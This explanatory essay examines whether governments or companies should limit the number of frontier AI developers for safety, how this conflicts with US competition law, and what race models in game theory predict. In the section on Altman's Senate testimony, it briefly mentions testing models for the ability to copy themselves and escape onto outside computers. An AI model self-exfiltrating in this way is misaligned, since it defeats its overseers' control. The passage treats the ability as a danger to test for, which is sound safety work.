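# Limiting the Number of Frontier AI Developers: The Safety Argument and Its Conflict with Competition Policy

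## What does it mean to limit the number of frontier developers?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few organisations can pay for the computing power this takes. Between one and nine developers qualified in late 2026, depending on how "near" is defined, and all of them were American or Chinese. Some people who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, think the number should stay small and that governments should help keep it small. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) presumes instead that the public does better when companies have more rivals.

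*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short note from the research group AI Impacts, gives a simple version of the safety argument. A company that has a clear lead and cares about safety has room to move cautiously, but when several companies are close together, each may cut corners to get ahead. AI Impacts doubts that the incentives really make AI development a race, but thinks companies that believe they are in one will speed up anyway. They would be less likely to believe this if they had fewer competitors, or none.

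A small group of developers should also find it easier to agree to slow down. Two developers have only each other to persuade and monitor, while six form fifteen pairs. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) report a related claim by safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They also grant that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to "breakneck competition", since society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. This benefit depends on the developer being responsible, because a careless monopolist would face no pressure from rivals to rush, but also no risk of losing customers to them.

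### Safety rules, agreements and entry limits

Suppose a government requires every developer to run expensive tests before releasing a model. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for them, but a start-up may give up. The rule is then a barrier to entry, a cost or requirement that keeps some newcomers out, even if the officials who wrote it would have welcomed more of them. Vipra and Korinek explain that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs least on the largest companies. They name safety standards and restrictions on computing power as rules that could entrench existing developers, and they note that the heads of Google and OpenAI both asked for more regulation in 2023. A safety rule can be good even if established companies want it for bad reasons.

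An agreement among existing developers binds only the companies that join, so it does not stop a newcomer from training a model. In July 2023 a group of leading developers made voluntary safety commitments backed by the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That September, Vipra and Korinek could not yet tell whether the forum would lean towards collusion or cooperation. A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers commit to slow the growth of capabilities together, could even attract newcomers, since the leaders would be easier to catch. Such agreements limit entry only if the members also act against outsiders, for instance by persuading chip suppliers not to serve them.

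An entry limit is a measure whose aim, not just its side effect, is to keep the number of frontier developers small. If a tenth company met every safety requirement in force, a regulator applying a safety rule would let it in, and the members of an agreement might ask it to sign. Whoever enforces an entry limit would turn it away because there were already nine developers.

The test doesn't settle every case, because a government could set a standard that it knows no newcomer can meet. Only the government's motive would then distinguish a safety rule from an entry limit. Motives are hard to prove, which is one reason critics and supporters of AI regulation so often fail to address each other's arguments about the same bill.

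### How a government or a coalition could impose one

There are several routes, and they could be combined:

- A government could require a licence for training models above a certain size or capability and issue only a fixed number of licences.
- Competition authorities could allow frontier developers to merge with one another where they would normally object.
- Governments, or the few companies that make advanced chips, could ration computing power so that only chosen developers get enough for a frontier training run.
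- One state, or several states by treaty, could run a single frontier project and forbid all others.
- A coalition of developers or states that accept common safety rules could reserve benefits, such as chips or access to one another's models, for its members.

A merger immediately reduces the number of developers but doesn't stop new ones from appearing, so a merger alone limits the number only temporarily. Capping licences or rationing chips keeps newcomers out, at least where the governments concerned can enforce the limits. A coalition that reserves its benefits for members makes it harder, but not impossible, to compete from outside, and a rich or state-backed developer might accept that disadvantage to keep its freedom to move faster.

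Rationing also depends on who owns the supply chain. AI Impacts imagines an industry in which one company makes the chips, another maintains the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains the base models and a fifth adapts them to particular uses. Any of the five could slow development if it became alarmed, because the others would have no alternative supplier, but probably none could stop development altogether. AI Impacts therefore favours horizontal integration, in which companies that do the same thing merge or cooperate, and opposes vertical integration, in which a company takes over its own suppliers or customers. A company that owned every layer would have no competitors to race, but safety would then depend entirely on that company's caution.

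The number of frontier developers might also stay small without any policy. A market is a natural monopoly when one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two could. Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends this way, because training costs a great deal, answering one more question costs very little, and a second developer has to pay for training again. They think regulators should keep the market contestable, meaning that a newcomer with a better product can enter, rather than decide how many developers there should be.

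*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), argues that each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, while better methods steadily lower the cost of reaching any given level. The best model is therefore enormously expensive to build, but an equally good one is cheap to build six months later. If Goldstein and Salib are right, an entry limit would have to hold back a steady stream of followers, and it would need a rule on whether a developer six months behind counts as a frontier developer.

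### How many frontier developers are there?

Goldstein and Salib count three developers at the very front, "maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, which newer rankings list as SpaceXAI. Other counts from 2026 are lower or higher.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several evaluations into one Intelligence Index. According to its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six developers had a model scoring above 50 on July 17: Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta from the United States, and Moonshot AI and Z AI from China. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, and for most of the time since late 2022, one or two developers had been at the frontier.

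Google was missing from the six. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) still placed it seventh, behind all of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, then took the lead, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI stood second in the middle of that month. (Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, so the 65 does not compare with scores from July.)

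Which developers count as frontier depends as much on the test as on the date. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers office work across 44 occupations. Its top fifteen entries in late November came from Anthropic, Meta, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and none came from OpenAI. The top three, from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, were within each other's margins of error. American developers led more clearly in Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes. Its ranking for November 16 to 22 had only Google, Meta and Anthropic in the top ten and the best Chinese model in 22nd place, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The summary's ranking for web-interface coding had four OpenAI models and one from Alibaba in the top ten. IT之家 cautions that the votes reflect what users like, not capability.

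| Who counts | Number | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the Intelligence Index after Claude Fable 5.2's release, November 2026 | 1 | Anthropic | none |
| First or second on that index at some point in November 2026 | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | none |
| Above 50 on that index, July 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Moonshot, Z AI |
| Among the top fifteen entries on the office-work test, late November 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, Google, Meta | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
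| In any of the rows above | 9 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z AI |

A definition can also use the number of months a developer trails the leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that American developers had made every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A three-month limit would have excluded every Chinese developer over that period. A one-year limit would have included at least one most of the time, along with the developers of many open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed by about four months since January 2026.

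Nine is probably the most useful figure for policy, since a developer a few months behind can take the lead with one good release. The count is uncertain, though, because public rankings would leave out a secret state project and any model a developer withholds from the public, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricted to approved security customers.

This is a practical difficulty for an entry limit. If a licensing authority had closed entry in May 2026 using the July threshold, it would have admitted two companies. If it had instead admitted the top six in September, it would have excluded Google shortly before Google took first place.

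### What competition law forbids

US competition law treats agreements between companies differently from the conduct of a single company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, meaning agreements that limit competition. Section 1 does not apply if OpenAI decides alone to hold back a model for six months, because it has agreed with nobody. If OpenAI and Anthropic promise each other to wait six months, a court can examine that agreement, even though the delay and the reason for it are the same. A company that sees a rival slow down and independently decides to do the same has not, by that alone, made an agreement.

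Courts judge agreements by two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without examining their effects, so the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the challenger first has to show harm to competition in some market. The companies may answer with a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could have offered alone, and the challenger may reply that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit. It is harder to say how American courts treat a safety benefit, but they weigh effects on competition, so safety does not automatically count in the companies' favour.

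Good intentions do not generally protect agreements between companies from competition law. Vipra and Korinek point out that companies' agreements to reduce the environmental harm of their products have sometimes caused problems under that law, and want regulators to state in advance which AI safety agreements they will permit.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, for example through contracts that stop suppliers from selling chips to rivals. A company may still lawfully become dominant because its product is better. A frontier developer that acted alone to keep the field small would risk breaking this law once it had enough market power.

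The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the US authorities review large mergers before they take effect. They often start with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. For five developers with 20 per cent each, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, it rises by 800 to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. The guidelines that the US authorities issued in 2023 presumed harm when a merger raised the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, so this merger would meet both conditions. The European Union has comparable rules on agreements, dominant companies and mergers.

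All of these rules bind companies, but a legislature could pass a statute capping the number of licences at nine, or grant an antitrust exemption, which is a law or official decision that shields an agreement among competitors. Without a statute or exemption, developers that agreed to limit their own number would be doing roughly what section 1 is meant to prevent.

The presumption in favour of competition comes from the economics of market power. Goldstein and Salib note that companies without serious competitors can charge too much or let quality slip, and that their workers and suppliers can suffer as well as their customers. A monopolist also sells less than would be best for society, because it has to lower its price to sell more. Vipra and Korinek point out that selling less can be a benefit when a product harms people who neither make it nor buy it. If AI models cause accidents or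 help criminals, fewer of them may be better. AI Impacts, writing about safety, similarly argues that the presumption in favour of competition holds as long as technological progress is unambiguously good.

Fewer sales would not necessarily mean slower development, though. Vipra and Korinek add that a few companies earning monopoly profits would have more money for larger training runs than many companies with thin margins, and more power to corner the supply of chips and talent. A small group of developers could therefore build dangerous models sooner, even while selling less AI to the public.

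## Has anyone argued that having fewer developers is the point?

A few people have argued this openly, though none of them runs a frontier developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the weaker claim that there will be few frontier developers and that this has some benefits. Others in the industry have only asked for regulation, and critics have accused them of wanting it to keep newcomers out.

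### Open arguments for fewer developers

AI Impacts makes the argument most plainly, in an undated note on horizontal integration that cites an essay from 2023. The note presents having fewer developers as a way to slow AI down. In the industry it describes, the companies themselves would merge or cooperate until one remained at each stage of production. AI Impacts doesn't explain how they would get such mergers past competition authorities, or what would happen when a new company appeared, so the note expresses a preference about the shape of the industry and is far from a policy.

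Some people inside the industry may have wanted fewer developers. AI Impacts quotes a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that DeepMind, now part of Google, had hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work without anyone racing them. This would have limited the number of developers through hiring alone, without any law or agreement. Alexander labelled the remark speculative, so it is weak evidence of what DeepMind's founders wanted, and the founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended any such prospect.

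A much more detailed proposal came in October 2023. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted a single institution to be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) They call this "monopolization" without embarrassment. It would work roughly as follows:

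- States sign a treaty, and each orders the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block training runs above a set size. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- One highly secure facility is exempt from the ban. Member states support it jointly and share the benefits of its work.
- Members keep track of advanced chips, and they withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stay out or break the rules.
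- The limit falls over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

The suggested limit is strict, at a tenth of the amount at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". Single-purpose systems, such as those that read medical images, would remain unrestricted.

Hausenloy and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a monopoly over ordinary regulation. First, testing a finished model may come too late, since a system could gain dangerous abilities during training. Somebody has to watch the training and be able to stop it, which they think requires a central facility. Second, safer designs may perform worse, at least at first, and would lose customers to unsafe ones in a competitive market. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the performance of existing models with designs they could prove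 safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

Neither reason fully justifies having a single developer. Inspectors with the power to halt a training run could work in several companies' facilities, and nine frontier developers would not need many inspectors. A safety standard that bound every developer equally would also stop unsafe designs from winning customers. A monopoly is the better choice only if inspectors would miss problems or some developers would evade the standard. That may well be true, but the proposal doesn't show it.

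The precedents also give weaker support than they seem to for reserving development to one organization. Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to ITER, an international fusion reactor. Both are unique because they cost so much, and no treaty forbids building a second of either. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted all producers rather than reserving production for one.

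Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security harder. The nine frontier developers of late 2026 would fit within that limit, so this version would change who controls the laboratories more than how many there are. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans.

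*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the risk of human extinction from AI, repeated the idea the same month. It would make MAGIC the world's only AGI project, under a global cap on computing power, and presents this as a way to put the technology under democratic oversight.

Proposals for a government-led project don't always include a ban on others. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) gives tentative reasons why a coalition of democratic governments should run the first project to build AGI, though it is explicitly not an overall case for such a project. The main worry is that whoever builds AGI first could become a de facto world government, and that a company or single state in that position might rule as an autocrat. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* asks whether merging Western efforts would really weaken the race.

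### Bostrom on the number of competitors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the worry behind these proposals. If a developer has built a powerful system but needs another six months to make it controllable, waiting could give the lead to a less careful rival close behind. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one would go ahead without safeguards. The same concern led to formal models of AI races that treat the number of teams as a variable.

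None of this commits Bostrom to an entry limit, because a crowded field also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) leaves the number of developers open, suggesting that "one or more corporations" could develop AGI under conditions set by governments and with shareholders from many countries. Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo, and says he offers it for comparison with other options and without a high level of conviction.

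### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, which would reduce the number of developers by one. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI repeated the commitment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023.

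The promise excludes nobody else, so it isn't an entry limit in the usual sense. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. That decision might be manageable with one clear leader, but in 2026 about three developers were at the very front, and the Charter gives no guidance on what to do if two of them qualify, or if each thinks it is the careful one. If every developer made the same promise and agreed on who was ahead, the field could shrink to a single project without any government involvement, though it is more likely that they would all disagree.

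OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its head did not repeat the promise to stop competing in *Our principles*, published on April 26 (Altman, 2026). He wrote instead that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few". He did expect periods in which OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman also defended vertical integration, which AI Impacts warns against, as a way to lower costs.

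### Altman at the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee that was considering rules for AI (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator Cory Booker said the concentration of corporate power in the industry terrified him, and asked whether Altman was worried too. Altman replied that he expected many people to develop models but only a relatively small number of companies to work at the leading edge.

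Booker asked whether there was danger in that. Altman said there were both benefits and dangers. He suggested that supervision would be easier with fewer developers "that you really have to keep a careful eye on". But he added that there had to be enough developers "that consumers have choice, that we have different ideas", and he was confident there would be, because the market was so valuable.

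This argument is that a small number of developers is easier to watch. Altman didn't ask the senators to keep the number down, and he thought costs would do that. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, he told Booker that few companies would be able to train frontier models "just because of the resources required". This is still a convenient position for the head of one of those companies. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, was frightened that a few companies could influence what people believe.

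Altman also proposed licensing at the same hearing, and this is the part that critics remember. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to take a licence away, he agreed. Senator John Kennedy wanted specifics, and Altman gave him three:

1. A new agency would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence.
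2. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, for example whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts would check whether the developer complied.

Altman did not propose a maximum number of licences. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, since the models of 2023 did not need it. By the definition used earlier, his proposal is a safety rule that raises a barrier to entry. It could still work like an entry limit if, for instance, the agency took years to answer applications.

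The texts so far compare like this:

| Text | What would limit the number | How many would remain | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 or later | Mergers and cooperation | One at each stage of production | The companies |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | A treaty banning large training runs elsewhere | One, or a network of fewer than ten | Member states |
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI's own withdrawal | One fewer than before | OpenAI |
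| Altman at the Senate, May 2023 | Training costs, plus a licence | No fixed number, but enough for consumers to have a choice | A licensing agency |
| Bostrom, 2025 | No cap, only conditions set by governments | One or more | Governments and companies |

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, came up at the hearing as a risk to plan for. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Marcus answered that the rules might achieve little for safety while burdening small companies so much that only big ones could comply. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, also warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI. She first said no new agency was needed, but later told Booker she could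 imagine the need for a specialised one.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly accused Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. That same month Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team, said some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Both critics had a stake in the matter, most obviously LeCun, since Meta was giving its models away. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear as part of a regulatory capture strategy.

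The usual reply is that the proposed rules exempt small companies. Altman made a version of this argument to Welch before the accusations started. He wanted regulators to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead without slowing down start-ups or open-source projects, though he thought those would still have to comply with some rules. California lawmakers later wrote cost and revenue thresholds into bills. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

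This reply works well for the large majority of start-ups, which build products on other companies' models or train small ones of their own. It works less well for a company that wants to join the frontier, because that company must eventually cross the threshold. By then the burden may be modest. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would equal the whole training budget of a company spending $5 million on training, but only 5 per cent of the training budget of one spending $100 million. A licence requirement is more worrying than a fixed cost, because an agency can refuse or delay a licence however much the company spends.

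The exemptions also weaken safety. Altman told Welch that a smaller model can still cause great harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. If Goldstein and Salib are right that an equally good model is cheap to build six months later, a threshold based on training cost will soon miss models as capable as those it was written for. Lowering the threshold, as Hausenloy and colleagues would, covers more of these models but also more newcomers, so lawmakers can't solve both problems with the threshold alone.

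OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the accusation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. But a company that wanted regulation mainly to burden newcomers would also have had little reason to support that bill, which was aimed at companies like OpenAI. The episode is also consistent with a company that favored regulation in principle more than in practice.

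### What the rarity of the open argument says about motives

Open calls for fewer developers are rare, and those from AI Impacts and MAGIC's supporters came from outside the leading companies. This makes it hard to assume that someone who supports a costly safety rule secretly wants fewer developers. Researchers can advocate an entry limit without legal risk, but most who worry about races have asked for other measures, such as testing, licences or more time.

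We can infer much less from the companies' silence. A frontier developer that said in writing that it wanted fewer rivals would give evidence to any competition authority that later investigated it, so its lawyers would advise against doing so whatever its executives believed. Altman's answer to Booker is interesting partly because he said as much as he did. The same doubt applied to the calls by leading developers in 2026 to slow down together.

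The specific provisions a company supports are more informative. A developer that backs thresholds, quick licensing decisions and appeals for rejected applicants gives up most of what it could gain from capture. If it supports strict rules but opposes those provisions, the accusation of capture becomes more plausible, even if the safety argument for the rules is sound.

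## Do fewer competitors take fewer risks?

The main safety argument for an entry limit depends on a developer with fewer rivals taking fewer risks. Nobody can test this by removing frontier developers, so most of the evidence comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The models mostly support the claim, but in these models, going from nine developers to eight hardly matters, while going from two to one matters a great deal. The leader's distance from its nearest rival often matters more than the number of rivals.

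### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

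A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader A and the runner-up B, and let Δ be A's lead in capability. A wants to be as safe as possible, because a disaster would make its victory worthless, but if it is too cautious B can overtake it. The highest safety level A can afford follows from B's options:

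1. To overtake A, B has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its safety level must be just below s − Δ, where s is A's level.
2. If B wins this way, its expected payoff is about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works well.
3. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. B holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

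One unit of capability in this model is the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose that would save a real developer ten months. A lead of seven months, roughly the average American lead over Chinese models since 2023, would then be Δ = 0.7. With e = 1, the leader would run a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and with a lead of only one month the risk would be 90 per cent. Halving e would make the seven-month leader completely safe, but the one-month leader would still run an 80 per cent risk. (The ten months are invented, and nobody has measured e.)

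### How much does each rival add?

The number of teams affects s = Δ/e only through Δ, the gap between the two best teams, which is likely to be smaller in a larger field. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap with n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, this is also the leader's average safety level, so the risk of disaster is n/(n + 1). The general formula for this risk in Armstrong and colleagues, for capabilities between 0 and μ with μ no larger than e, is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), which gives the same result when μ = e = 1.

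A wider range of capabilities makes large leads more common. The formula then needs an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because a lead larger than e can't make the leader any safer than completely safe. For two teams with μ = 4 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 4/3 + 27/48, or about 0.23. The same calculation for other numbers of teams gives:

| Teams | Risk of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Risk of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 4 |
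|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The zeros in the top row follow mostly from the assumption that the only drawback of precautions is slower progress. A lone team has no competitor to beat, so it takes every precaution.

The absolute risks depend on invented ranges and aren't forecasts, but the differences between rows are more informative. Going from nine teams to eight lowers the risk by about one percentage point in the narrow range and three in the wide one. Going from three to two lowers it by eight or nine points, and removing the last rival eliminates it. These differences support a single project like MAGIC much better than a cap of nine licences, which would be less than one point safer than a cap of ten if capabilities were close together.

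Other changes can matter as much as the number of teams. Five teams in the wide range are safer than two in the narrow one. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 among five teams in the narrow range would cut their risk from 0.83 to 0.67, as much as reducing the number of teams from five to two.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study one way of lowering enmity. Companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI, so losing the race is less bad for them. If they pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half. It falls by less if they care less about the causes that receive the money.

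Armstrong and colleagues favour fewer teams in most situations, and they think the best way to achieve this is to encourage groups to merge. They separately recommend reducing enmity, and joint projects could serve both purposes.

### Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Supporters of a small club of developers might expect its members to be safer because they would know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that this can make things worse. They compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams so uncertain about what building AI requires that they don't know even that. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks:

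| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only its own capability | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.23 | 0.45 |

A team with no information about the race has to choose one safety level for every situation. It can't tell whether the race is close, and cutting corners would add risk even when it was going to win anyway. With full information, teams can see when the race is close, and the leader then lowers its safety to stay ahead.

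In the narrow range with e = 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a risk of 0.67, the same as three teams that know no one's capabilities, not even their own. If two developers excluded a third and then shared everything about their capabilities, they would therefore lose the whole benefit of the exclusion. But when enmity is low and capabilities are close together, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own, though not safer than teams that know none.

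More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the formula gives a risk of about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them.

Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that governments should split developers up. They think this would help only in very specific situations, and the separated teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. Today's frontier developers probably aren't in such a situation, because they can compare their released models on public rankings, although they know less about their rivals' internal models.

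The result on information also depends on teams choosing their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder, because a company that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Sharing information might therefore help a small group of developers if they could use it to enforce an agreement, but might hurt them if they could use it only to judge how much safety to give up.

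### The chance that somebody is careless

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers with a different kind of model. In it, developers copy whichever of their competitors are doing well, as in models of evolution, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed v (1.5 in the main example). The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A careless developer also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In the simulations, 100 developers race in small groups, and others copy the more successful ones.

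When the race is short and the prize is large, two thresholds matter:

- Developers earn more if all are careful than if all are careless when p is above 1 − 1/v. At v = 1.5 this is 0.33.
- Careful behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where N is the number of teams in a race and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two teams at v = 1.5 this is 0.78.

Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone. Developers in this zone would all be better off if everyone were careful, but imitation makes them careless. For five teams, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, so careful behavior spreads on its own only if carelessness is almost certain to end badly. This is because a careful developer wins a share of the prize only if everyone in its race is careful, and a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer.

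The formula gives an upper threshold of 0.88 for three teams and 0.97 for nine. Going from nine teams to eight lowers it by less than half a percentage point, while setting N = 1 lowers it to 0.33, where the dilemma zone disappears. The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows the same pattern for a different reason. In their model, extra teams are dangerous because one of them is likely to be close behind the leader, whereas in this one all developers start level and the danger is that any of them might cut corners.

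These results have important limits as a guide to policy. Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as the average payoff to developers, which leaves out harm to the public. That is why they can conclude that carelessness is best when p is below 0.33 in a short race. In the main version of their model, a setback also hurts only the careless developer, although spreading the harm to its competitors doesn't change the thresholds for short races. In long races, where regular income matters more than the final prize, careful developers usually prevail, and Han and colleagues worry about too much caution instead.

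### Is it the number or the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a newer model to try to measure how much each cause of racing contributes. In the model, each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research brings the end of the race closer but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all of them.

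Developers go faster than they would if they set a common pace, because each counts only its own share of the extra danger and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving earlier. In Gan's scenario with three developers, racing through the final stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common pace chosen to suit the three of them would take 69 months, with a risk of 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the calculation shows how large the effect of rivalry could be under those assumptions.

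In this model, adding developers makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on how many there are. If every developer adds its own danger, each may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

Most of the difference in risk between racing and the common pace comes from the prize. Removing the prize first eliminates over 90 per cent of that difference. The prize's share depends on the order in which the two causes are removed, because each strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25 per cent risk.

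Two developers can compete for a prize as fiercely as nine, which weakens the case for a modest entry limit. The problem of shared danger also shrinks slowly as the number of developers falls. With nine developers, each counts a ninth of the danger it creates for the industry, and with eight it counts an eighth. Only a sole developer would count all of it.

### People in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a game of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor.

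In every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

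From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

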